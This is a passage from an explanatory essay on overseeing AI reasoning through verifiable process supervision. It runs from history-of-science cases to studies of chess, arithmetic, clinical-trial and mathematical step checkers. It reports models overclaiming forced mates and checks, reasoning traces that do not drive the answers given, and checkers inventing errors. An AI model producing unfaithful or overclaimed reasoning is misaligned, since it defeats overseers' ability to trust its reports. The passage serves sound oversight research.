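In the gas test, the first four steps produce something like this:

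| Claim | What it assumes | Who could accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The water stood at one mark, then at a higher one | The observer read the marks correctly | Both chemists |
| The gas lost a certain volume | The tube didn't leak, and the temperature was steady | Both chemists |
| The gas contained little phlogiston | A gas shrinks as it takes up phlogiston from nitrous air | Priestley |
| The gas contained much oxygen | Nitrous air combines with oxygen | Lavoisier |

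The second row still assumes a lot of theory, including that gases contract when they cool, but this isn't a problem because neither chemist questioned it. Their agreement on the first two rows didn't settle the dispute, because each could explain the change in volume. To decide between the theories, they needed a case where the theories predicted different readings.

One of Norton's historical cases shows how winding back can locate an error. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium, the heaviest element then known, with neutrons. One of the radioactive products had a half-life of 13 minutes. Chemical separations seemed to rule out uranium and eight lighter elements, the lightest of which was lead. Fermi therefore suggested that the product might be a new element heavier than uranium.

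The inference relied on an assumption that Fermi had stated in his paper. He listed the reactions he thought possible, all of which would leave an atom close to uranium in the periodic table. In 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch announced that a uranium nucleus can split into much smaller ones. Anyone could then reexamine Fermi's half-life and separations without the faulty assumption and see that he had not checked enough of the lighter elements.

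Nobody wound back soon enough to save the five years of research in between. The assumption looked so safe that Otto Hahn's group in Berlin repeated Fermi's list of reactions in 1936. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might break into large fragments, but she had no experiment or theory to support this. The third step is the difficult one because winding back removes an assumption once somebody has thought to question it, but doesn't help find one that everybody shares.

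When the record is good, the last step can be almost mechanical. Edwin Hubble estimated the distances of galaxies from stars called Cepheids, whose true brightness astronomers thought they knew. By the early 1950s, astronomers had found that these Cepheids were nearly 1.5 magnitudes brighter than they had supposed, a factor of 10^(1.5/2.5), or about 4. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a star four times as bright as supposed must be twice as far away to look the same from Earth. Astronomers could therefore double the distances without changing the recorded brightnesses.

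### When the records are missing

In the 1920s Albert Michelson timed light between two Californian mountains about 35 km apart. Surveyors had measured the distance to within one part in two million, or less than 2 cm. An earthquake struck between the survey and the timing, and one physicist thought it might have moved the mountains several feet relative to each other. Nobody had measured the distance again at the right moment, so physicists could tell that the result was doubtful but could not correct it.

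Theory also affects which records exist. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would measure the weight of the stone, the height it had been raised to and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would measure the pendulum's length and the angle and time of each swing. Even if the two men saw the same thing, nobody could later recover the time of a swing from the Aristotelian's notebook. An overseer has the same problem with an agent that saves only the measurements relevant to its own hypothesis.

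The philosopher Nora Boyd, from whom Norton took the image of winding back, therefore counts information about a result's history as part of the evidence. As Norton explains in the draft chapter *Experience as a Process* (2025), Boyd distinguishes information about how researchers collected the data from information about how they processed it. If an AI agent deletes the raw file after cleaning it but describes in detail where the file came from, it has kept the information about collection but lost much of the information about processing.

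With enough of this information, a record can stay useful after its original purpose is gone. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses to make predictions, and geophysicists now use their tablets to study how the earth's rotation has slowed. If the information is missing, agreement between separate records can partly replace it. A Chinese monk's account of a huge star in 1006 would be weak evidence by itself, but historians have found as many as 30 accounts of the star from China, Japan, the Arab world and Europe.

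### Feyerabend's claim and the speed of light in water

Winding back works only if the two sides share some description, and Feyerabend held that sufficiently different theories share none. One of his examples was the choice between Hendrik Lorentz's theory, in which light travels through a medium called the ether, and Einstein's special relativity. Norton answers with the evidence that Einstein used.

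In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water. Light travels at speed c in empty space and at c/n in still water, where n is the water's refractive index, about 1.33. One might expect water flowing at speed v in the same direction as the light to add the whole of v. Fizeau found instead that the speed was

c/n + v(1 − 1/n²)

so the light gained only about 43% of the water's speed. Ether theorists explained the fraction by supposing that moving water drags the ether partly along with it. In special relativity there is no drag, and the two speeds combine as

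(c/n + v) / (1 + v/(nc))

When v is tiny compared with c, this gives almost exactly the same value. Both sides could accept the measurements behind it. Fizeau's refractive index came from the bending of light, the speed of the water from the volume delivered in a given time, and the speed of the light from shifts in a pattern of bright and dark fringes.

Feyerabend could object that "speed" means different things in the two theories. Norton replies that this has no practical effect on the numbers at such low speeds. He makes the same point about the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars, which James Bradley discovered in the 1720s and which Einstein also found important. The relativistic correction to Bradley's rule is less than one part in a hundred million.

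The two sides could also agree on what would count against them. In 1926 Dayton Miller reported fringe shifts that varied with the time of day, and attributed them to the ether. Supporters and critics both accepted that such shifts, if real, would favour the ether over relativity. Einstein suspected that uneven temperatures in the apparatus had caused them. Everyone could understand the argument, which was about whether Miller's record was sound.

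These cases show that deeply different theories can still have something in common. They don't prove that every pair of theories shares a usable description, although Norton thinks one can always be found if the records survive. An overseer will seldom face a gap as wide as the one between Lorentz and Einstein. A more common problem is a model that invents a measure, reports that a bridge design has a "resilience score" of 0.8, and bases its recommendation on the score. The overseer can ask for the loads and dimensions that went into the score and use those without deciding whether it means anything.

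### Chadwick's hidden switch

Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes that Ernest Rutherford's staff did not see, although both groups meant the same thing by "flash". Going back to the counts would not have helped resolve the dispute, because the two laboratories disagreed about the counts themselves.

James Chadwick could have watched the screen himself, but that would only have set his eyes against theirs. His secret switching gave him two rates to compare instead. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the assistants reported 30 flashes a minute in the normal setting and 28 with the particles blocked. Then only about two flashes a minute could be due to particles. In the notation used earlier for checks, Chadwick had found that

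P(flash reported | particles can arrive) ≈ P(flash reported | particles cannot arrive)

and a report that is about equally likely either way is almost no evidence. Both laboratories could accept this finding.

The assistants may well have known what their laboratory hoped to find. Chadwick hid from them only whether a real flash was possible at a given moment. Their expectations could still produce imaginary flashes, but these now appeared both when real flashes were possible and when they were not, so anybody could count them.

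In stepwise oversight, whoever checks a step should not know which result the conclusion depends on. In the earlier iron supplement example, the overseer can give a checker the trial's paper, its protocol and any published corrections, and ask how the researchers assigned patients to groups. The checker doesn't need to know that the recommendation depends on random assignment.

Even when the conclusion is concealed, a capable checker may guess it or work it out. The overseer can then measure the checker's bias, as astronomers learned to measure their own. In the 1790s the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant who timed the passage of stars 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than he did. Friedrich Bessel later showed that even careful observers differ in this way. By 1887 the observatory at Greenwich had a machine with artificial stars whose true passage times were known, so each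 observer could measure and correct for their own error.

An overseer can similarly mix steps known to be faulty in with the real ones and count how many of the faulty steps the checker passes. The planted faults need to resemble mistakes that models actually make, and some should lead to right answers, since checkers tend to miss those.

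## Chess analysis checked claim by claim

Two people can agree on where the pieces are on a chessboard while disagreeing about what the position means, as with Priestley's water levels. Chess also has exact rules, and programs that play far better than any person. This makes it convenient for testing verifiable process supervision, a training method in which a program checks individual claims in a model's reasoning trace and rewards the true ones. Kim and colleagues used the method to train models to find the best move in positions with an average of 27 legal moves. Their main experiments used two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one based on Llama.

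### From a sentence to a score

A simple program cannot check free-form reasoning, so the researchers first taught the models a fixed format. They took 10,000 positions that the chess engine Stockfish had analysed and used a template to turn each analysis into a written trace. The trace covers up to three candidate moves in turn and gives, for each one, whether it captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, the advantage in pawns, the chance of winning, and the likely continuation. A model that has learned to imitate these traces writes sentences like "Black's win rate is about 87.03%" in the same form every time, so a program can find the number by matching the pattern.

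The models learned to make the claims correct in a second stage, reinforcement learning on 50,000 chess puzzles. A model wrote eight traces for each position, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score of a trace was

R = R_form + R_acc + (w₁r₁ + … + w₇r₇)

R_form rewards the right layout. R_acc rewards a strong final move, using a separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. Each r is a score between 0 and 1 for one of seven kinds of claim, and the weights w add up to 1.

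A claimed win rate scores 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and 0 if it is more than 10 points off, and the score falls linearly in between. A claim that is 5 points off scores 1 − 4.9/9.9, or about 0.51. A claim about a capture has to name the right piece and square. A required claim that the model leaves out scores 0.

The weights shift towards the kinds of claim the models still get wrong. All seven start at 1/7, or about 0.143. The models soon mastered claims about check, and the weight on those claims fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps. The weight on continuations, the hardest claims, had risen to 0.24 by step 300.

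For the Llama-based model, the results were:

| Measure | What settles it | Format training only | Then rewarded for moves | Then rewarded for moves and claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best move found | Engine | 0.215 | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| Captures described correctly | Rules | 0.463 | 0.120 | 0.523 |
| Checks identified | Rules | 0.677 | 0.441 | 0.996 |
| Average win-rate error, in points | Engine | 34.6 | 73.2 | 28.6 |
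| Continuation matches the engine's | Engine | 0.341 | 0.330 | 0.362 |
| Move agrees with the model's own win rates | Trace | 0.978 | 0.312 | 0.985 |

When training rewarded only the move, the model chose the best move more than twice as often, but every measure of its reasoning got worse. Rewarding the claims as well produced equally good moves and better reasoning than before training.

### Claims that need only the rules

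Anyone who knows the rules can tell from the position whether a move captures something or gives check, without trusting the model or knowing which move is best. These claims therefore meet the first two conditions for an independent checkpoint. They often do poorly on the third, because plenty of bad moves give check. A claim that a move gives checkmate meets all three, because the rules settle whether it is true and no move can be better than checkmate.

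A forced mate several moves away is harder to check because the checker has to follow every possible reply. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a complete search is practical only to a depth of 8 to 10 half-moves, and a mate in five already needs nine. When Kim and colleagues rewarded models only for their moves, the models' output included claims far beyond that limit. In several examples, the model picked a move that gave check, and its output described a nonexistent "forced mate in 10".

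The test scores can miss this overclaiming. The score for checks covers only moves that actually give check, so a model that announced check every time would score perfectly. Rewarding only the move raised the Qwen model's score on checks from 0.651 to 0.936, while its score on captures fell from 0.399 to 0.215. The model may have become more likely to say "check" without understanding the board any better. Unlike the test score, the training reward also penalises false announcements of check.

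*The Weight of Silence* (2026) directly counts false claims of checkmate in other chess models. Reinforcement learning reduced these claims from 28 to zero in one comparison and from 19 to zero in another. The models still chose Stockfish's preferred move only 9–10% of the time, so they had stopped making this kind of false claim without getting better at finding the best move.

### Claims that need an engine

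Nobody can read a win rate off the board. Stockfish searches ahead and gives its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Kim and colleagues convert this into a win rate with a formula from Lichess, a chess website:

win rate = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

The formula lets a reader check two claims in a trace against each other. The paper's sample trace recommends that Black capture a pawn with a rook. It lists Black's advantage as "about +3.20 pawns" and Black's win rate as "about 87.03%". But by the formula, an advantage of 3.20 pawns gives a win rate of about 76.5%, and a win rate of 87.03% would require an advantage of 5.17 pawns.

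The two figures contradict each other only if they describe the same position. According to the paper's appendix, win rates come from centipawn scores, but it doesn't specify which position each sentence of the trace refers to. In the trace, Black is better "here" by 3.20 pawns, while the win rate is given "in this variation", which could mean a later point in the line. Even then, the difference would need explaining. Lichess points out that a good move cannot raise a player's winning chances, because the position was already that good before the move. If both sides play the best moves, the evaluation should therefore stay about the same, unless it changes as the engine searches deeper.

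If both figures describe one position and 3.20 is right, the win rate is 10.6 points too high and would earn no marks in training, although the trace is meant to teach the format. The example prints only the start of the position, so a reader can't simply run the engine on it. Attaching every number to a stated position would avoid the problem.

Even a correctly labelled win rate depends on a convention. Lichess based its formula on games between players rated about 2300, who are strong but much weaker than an engine, and warns that it may change the formula. Stockfish now defines a one-pawn advantage as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of itself. Lichess's formula gives 59% for the same advantage. Neither figure is wrong, because they describe different games, but the nine-point gap is large compared with the 0.1-point margin for full marks. In effect, the reward measures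 how well a model predicts Stockfish's evaluation after Lichess's conversion.

Stockfish's evaluation is itself a judgement. Stockfish discards most possible moves so that it can search deeply, and according to its FAQ, it therefore misses some short mates that a complete search would find. A position can also have two equally good replies, so a model can lose marks for predicting a continuation that is as good as the one Stockfish chose.

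The larger limitation for oversight is that the engine used to check the win rates can also find the best move, so an overseer who has Stockfish doesn't need the trace to decide which move to play. When no available checker can verify the conclusion, there would usually be nothing to compare claims like the win rates with. The claims about captures and checks are a better guide to such cases, because they can be verified just as well without an engine.

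### Claims that need only the trace

Kim and colleagues count a trace as consistent if the model's final move is the one to which it gave the highest win rate. A program can check this without looking at the chess position. The check is also easy to pass, because a model can choose a move for any reason and make up win rates that rank it highest. After format training alone, the Llama-based model was consistent in 97.8% of positions but found the best move in 21.5%.

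Failing the test is more informative than passing it, since a model that ranks one move highest in its trace and then plays another gives the overseer a reason to distrust the trace. But a low score can also mean that the model has stopped giving win rates. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for its move had a consistency of zero and an average win-rate error of 100 points. That is the penalty for a missing win rate, so the model had almost certainly stopped stating them. Kim and colleagues conclude that nearly 70% of the Llama-based model's moves contradicted its analysis, but in some of those cases the model may also have left out the win rates.

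They repeated the experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. This time the program checked whether each calculation was correct and whether the final answer matched the one reached in the reasoning.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
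| Then rewarded for answers | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Then rewarded for answers and claims | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Rewarding answers alone slightly improved the calculations in this model but worsened them in a version without prior reasoning training. In both models, the answers matched the reasoning less often. Using a check as a reward mostly improved what that check measured. For example, rewarding calculations but not consistency gave 0.906 on calculations and 0.817 on consistency.

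A model can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose a shop has 5 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 7 pencils. Asked how many are left, a model writes 5 × 12 = 60 and then 60 + 7 = 67. It should have subtracted 7, but checking the calculations and whether the answer matches the reasoning would not reveal the error.

### Whether the claims produce the move

In both chess and arithmetic, rewarding true claims barely changed how often the answer was right. A model can evidently find good moves without writing a sound analysis, so even when it writes a sound analysis with a good move, the analysis may not be why it chose that move.

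Kim and colleagues edited traces to test whether the final move depends on the written win rates. When they changed the order of the win rates, the model with supervised claims changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model rewarded only for moves. The first model therefore uses the win rates it writes. It may still have been leaning towards a move from the start and written win rates to match, since a model that did this could also follow the edited ones.

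Early training data seem to affect whether a model's answers are connected to its traces. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), chess models that first learned from single best moves often ended up giving answers unconnected with their traces, while models that first learned from longer sequences of moves mostly did not. The problem also occurs outside chess. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) that rewarding only answers made the reasoning matter less to the answer in 19 of 40 tasks.

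### What the format leaves out

Someone has to decide in advance which claims the format will contain. The chess format includes captures but not the reason a tempting alternative fails, which is often what a human player would most want to know. It also limits how many moves a trace compares. Even with supervised claims, the Llama-based model's candidates included only about half of the engine's top moves, so a trace can describe three poor moves accurately and omit the best one.

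*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes a common interface for such checks that lets the same training system use them in different fields. Each check receives one piece of intermediate work and the inputs needed to judge it, without the surrounding reasoning. The model keeps the reward for a correct piece whether or not it submits a valid final answer. The criteria differ by field, so someone has to write them for each field.

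### Medical trials and labels written backwards

Medicine already has formats of this kind. Reviewers who combine the results of clinical trials follow guidelines to judge how likely it is that each trial's design distorted its result. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make these judgements by answering fixed questions, choosing from fixed answers. For random assignment, the questions are whether the paper reports a method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the next assignment, and whether the groups differed at the start. A rule then turns the answers into a low, moderate or high risk of bias.

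On the main test set, 81.5% of verdicts were correct when only the verdict was rewarded, 87.9% when the steps were rewarded as well, and 78.2% when an AI judge scored the steps instead. Rewarding the steps helped less on trials from a different set of reviews, where it raised accuracy from 56.8% to 60.7%. Unlike in chess, supervising the steps improved the answers. The model's verdict matched the one implied by its own step answers in 89.5% of cases. An overseer could raise that to 100% by applying the rule to the step answers and ignoring the model's verdict.

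These questions look like good checkpoints, as does the claim about random assignment in the iron supplement example, but a model that already knew the verdict wrote the answer key. Pronesti and colleagues gave a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, each paper together with the human reviewers' verdict and asked it for step answers that would justify the verdict. The program that marks the steps is exact, but it compares them with those answers.

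The rule for random assignment shows how this can go wrong. It allows a verdict of high risk only if the method wasn't random or the groups probably differed at the start. If the human reviewers reached that verdict for another reason or by mistake, a model that must justify it has to assert one of those two things, even if the paper supports neither. Training then rewards the smaller model for repeating that claim.

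Two master's students checked 20 of the resulting traces by hand and found that all 20 followed a valid path and 96.7% of the step answers were right. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one trace in ten were invalid, a random sample of 20 would contain no invalid traces about 12% of the time.

*GRPO-VPS*, a different method that also uses the phrase "verifiable process supervision", relies even more directly on the known correct answer. It scores steps by the probability the model assigns to that answer as its reasoning proceeds, so it has no separate check on whether a step is true. For the medical questions, blind reviewers could supply the answer key instead. The first trials to re-examine would be those where the reviewers' answers imply a different verdict from the published one.

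## Mathematical solutions graded step by step

Kim and colleagues could settle most claims about chess with an engine, but no comparable program can judge the steps of an ordinary written solution in mathematics. A program can compare the final answer with a known one. Somebody still has to decide whether a step such as "so the triangle is isosceles" follows from the lines above it. Most research on process supervision has dealt with such judgements, because mathematics has thousands of problems with known answers, and their solutions divide easily into short steps.

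### The first experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the school word problems that Kim and colleagues later used. One version was given five worked examples and then learned from rewards for right answers. The other learned to imitate complete human solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer among them.

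The model rewarded for answers and the imitator were wrong about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems respectively. But when reviewers read solutions with right answers, they found a faulty step in 19.8% of the model's and 11.4% of the imitator's. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second calculation with "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

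Uesato and colleagues then used a separate scoring model to choose among the imitator's 96 solutions. A scorer trained on human step labels cut the share with faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 3.5%, and one trained only on whether final answers were right cut it to 4.4%. The second scorer's ratings of steps matched the human labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not carry over to other fields, since a wrong step in a school word problem seldom leads to the right answer. The small differences are also uncertain, because the 3.5% becomes 0.5% if both reviewers must object to a step and 6.5% if one objection is enough.

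Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to MATH, a set of competition problems, and used models based on GPT-4. They trained a scorer on about 800,000 human step labels, compared with 9,856 in Uesato and colleagues' study. The labels covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When picking one solution from a large pool for each problem, this scorer chose a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, beating both a scorer trained on answers and a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the scorer trained on steps reached 72.9%, the scorer trained on answers 63.8%, and the majority vote 61.3%.

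The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels again did better, at every amount of data tested. These step labels came from the large step scorer, though, because human labels would have cost too much.

Neither experiment reflects current practice. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of today's reasoning models largely to reinforcement learning that rewards final answers. GSM8K is also no longer difficult. A vote among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model now solves 93.8% of its problems, compared with 87.3% for the best system Uesato and colleagues built. Early step checkers read a step and produced a score, while many of the best now write an analysis of the solution before labeling anything.

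### What a human label records

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, defined as a step that is incorrect or that must be undone to reach the right solution. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had labelers mark steps as positive, neutral or negative. In nearly all of the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress. Requiring progress is close to the third condition for an independent checkpoint, that a claim bear on the conclusion.

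Labelers stop at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the next line may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. That line is correct only if the labeler takes the earlier ones for granted.

Unlike Chadwick's observers, none of these labelers worked blind. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions, so as not to favour one route, but revealed the final answer to help labelers sort out their own misunderstandings. They also mostly chose solutions that their current scorer rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, so labelers usually knew there was a mistake to find. Choosing such solutions helps with locating mistakes, but it yields relatively few examples of a bad step followed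 by a right answer, which is the case where Sun and colleagues found checkers weakest.

Even experts struggle to check solutions to harder problems without the answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find errors in solutions. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Each label required three of at most five annotators to agree, and about 30% of solutions did not meet this requirement. This rule makes the published labels more reliable, but it excludes many of the cases in which people could not agree about a step.

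Some labelling rules require a good step to be easy to check. *VersaPRM* (2025) counts a step as good only if a reader could verify it from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes long work to verify counts as bad even if it is true. This suits an overseer who wants local checks, but the overseer can't take a "bad" label to mean that the step is false.

Graders agree less when the criteria are vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that answer questions by searching documents, and measures agreement between graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 on answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where graders judged whether the step provided "new useful information".

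### Labels made from the known answer

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with automatic ones. A model takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, usually eight. The step's soft score is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches that answer and 0 otherwise.

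Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, and the problem is to find the total. The solution's first step is "In the afternoon the baker makes 40 × 2 = 90 rolls." Six of the eight continuations redo the multiplication, get 80 and finish with the right total of 120. The other two add 40 and 90 and answer 130. The false step therefore gets a soft score of 6/8, or 0.75, and a hard label of 1.

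The score measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is true. If a weaker model repaired the mistake only once in eight attempts, the same sentence would score 0.125. A true step can also score zero. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds only once in 50 attempts even from a sound beginning, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85.

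Such a label fails the first condition for an independent checkpoint, because calculating it requires the answer that the steps are supposed to support. It is also unavailable when nobody knows the answer, which is when an overseer most needs to check the steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared their hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations, 86% matched, but agreement fell with more continuations because the extra attempts gave false steps more chances to succeed. If a model can repair a false step a quarter of the time, that step has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of getting a hard label of 1 with four continuations, and a 90% chance with eight. The labels were also worse when the model that wrote the continuations had not trained on the questions being labelled. The researchers concluded that the model should learn the questions in advance, which makes the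 labels depend even more on knowing the answer.

A newer variant compares the scores before and after a step, so a step can lose marks for making success less likely. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this method for reasoning about software tests. The researchers reviewed 450 of the method's labels and changed 46, or about 10%. They might have disagreed more often if they had labelled the steps from scratch instead of correcting existing labels.

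Continuation labels are useful for choosing among solutions, because that task depends on how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer. On MATH, a scorer trained on them picked correct answers more often than one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, though it also had four times as much training data, from models more like those it was scoring. The human labels are much better for training a scorer to find faulty steps.

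### Finding the earliest error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. A checker has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. One problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and arrives at 28. The rule is false, since the cosine of 30° is about 0.87 and the cosine of 150° is about −0.87. Anyone with a calculator can check this step without knowing that the answer is 152.

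Half of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues sampled had right answers, but many of those contained errors. The share with errors rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, and reached 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which both have olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from 2024 models, so the rates for current models may be lower. Still, these results undermine the assumption behind continuation labels that a right answer usually means sound reasoning.

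The score on ProcessBench is F1, the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A checker that approves everything gets zero. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gives these scores:

| Checker | Training for the task | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Continuation labels | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
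| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human labels from Lightman and colleagues | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rewards for judging final answers | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The fifth checker learned from only 3,200 solutions. For each one, it wrote an analysis, labelled every step and judged whether the final answer was right. Its reward was 1 if that judgement was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. In a similar model, training raised the score by 13.9 points with the written analysis and by 0.7 points without it.

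The researchers give a lower bound on how much the analysis must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(e) − H(D | Y, R)

Here Z is the written analysis, Y the true step labels, D whether the answer is right, R what the model can tell before it writes, and e how often it misjudges the answer. The left side is the number of bits of information the analysis contains about the steps. The first term on the right is large when the answer is hard to judge at a glance, and the second is small when the checker judges the answer well. The third measures how much uncertainty remains about whether the answer is right once the step labels are known.

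ProcessBench's counts give a rough estimate of the third term. Half of the sampled solutions in each set had right answers, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right starts at one bit. Learning whether a solution contains a faulty step reduces this to about 0.11 bits on GSM8K, but only to about 0.70 bits on Omni-MATH, where many solutions with a faulty step still reach the right answer. The bound therefore guarantees little on the hardest problems.

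The checker nevertheless scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH. A checker that missed every faulty solution with a right answer could score at most 79.4 there, even with no other mistakes. So this one must catch some of those solutions, and it probably catches a fair number, because it is unlikely to be perfect on the rest.

The method works better with some models than others. Qwen2.5-7B quickly got better at judging answers, but its judgements of steps improved only briefly and then got worse. It had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without locating the error. An overseer who tracked only its accuracy on answers would have thought that training was going well.

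The gains were also smaller on AgentProcessBench, which tests whether checkers can find the first error in the work of agents that use tools. The best of the trained checkers averaged 49.1%. When an agent fails because it never looked something up, there may be no clearly wrong step to find. Harder mathematics is difficult to check for other reasons, and the checkers tested on Hard2Verify accepted most faulty steps as correct.

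### Where the reasoning went wrong

The first step that a checker rejects may not be where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many solutions the equation x² = 3x has, and a model writes:

1. Divide both sides by x, which gives x = 3.
2. So 3 is the only solution.
3. The answer is 1.

When the first step of a solution divides both sides of an equation by x, a checker may pass it as routine algebra and then reject the second step for omitting the solution x = 0. But the mistake was in the first step, which didn't consider that x might be zero. If the checker's verdict becomes a training label, the division counts as correct, because labelling schemes treat every step before the first marked error as correct.

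*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such cases. It checks whether each step is supported by the earlier text and whether it is a sound basis for the next step. If a step is supported but is not a sound basis for the next, the checker splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists up to five possible origins of the error, rewrites each in turn, and tests whether the inconsistency goes away. The results help it choose the most likely origin.

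The new method's benefit is clearest in long chains. On the shortest problems in an arithmetic task of adjustable length, it scored 98.4%, while a method that checks each step only against what came before scored 99.4%. On the longest problems, the new method scored 56.5% and the other scored 46.6%. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where solutions average about five steps, the new method's gains in finding errors ranged from 0 to 5.8 percentage points.

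Looking for hidden origins can also produce false alarms. In medical reasoning with planted errors, one model using the new method located 40.0% of the errors, up from 27.6%, but recognised only 71.1% of sound traces, down from 81.8%. An overseer who uses the method has to decide whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm. In either case, the overseer should be open to reviewing steps that passed a local check when a later step turns out to be false.

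### Checking a checker's objections

A checker rewarded only for its overall verdict can be rewarded for bad reasoning. For example, it might correctly reject a faulty proof but cite an error that isn't there. This problem matters more for proofs than for word problems, because a proof often has no final answer to compare with a known one.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a model that writes proofs and a verifier that looks for problems in them. Adding a stage called meta-verification, which evaluates the verifier's work, greatly reduced the number of problems the verifier invented. The proof writer also learns to find and fix problems before it submits a proof. As proofs get harder to check, the system uses more computation to verify them and turns the results into new training labels without human annotators.

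Checking a specific objection is usually easier than checking a whole proof. For example, looking at line 7 is enough to settle the objection that it divides by a quantity that may be zero. But a stage that examines only the verifier's objections can't find errors the verifier missed, so catching those depends on whether another check would notice them.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

*ScalePRM* (2025) aims to produce step labels without human annotators or known answers by putting more computation into AI verification. This avoids the circularity of continuation labels, but the labels are only as accurate as the AI graders. A grader provides an independent check only if it tends to catch the mistakes that the model makes.

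Language models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% would have agreed on the most popular one. The actual share varied across questions, spread evenly from about 23% to 100%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 400 models in three datasets and also found substantial agreement on wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

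The problem persists in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models in the vote may account for part of the shortfall.

These studies tested models on answering questions, and the results could be different for grading steps. A model that cannot solve a problem may still detect a wrong sign in a solution it is given. But a grader that has learned a false rule, such as the one about cosines, will probably pass a step that uses it.

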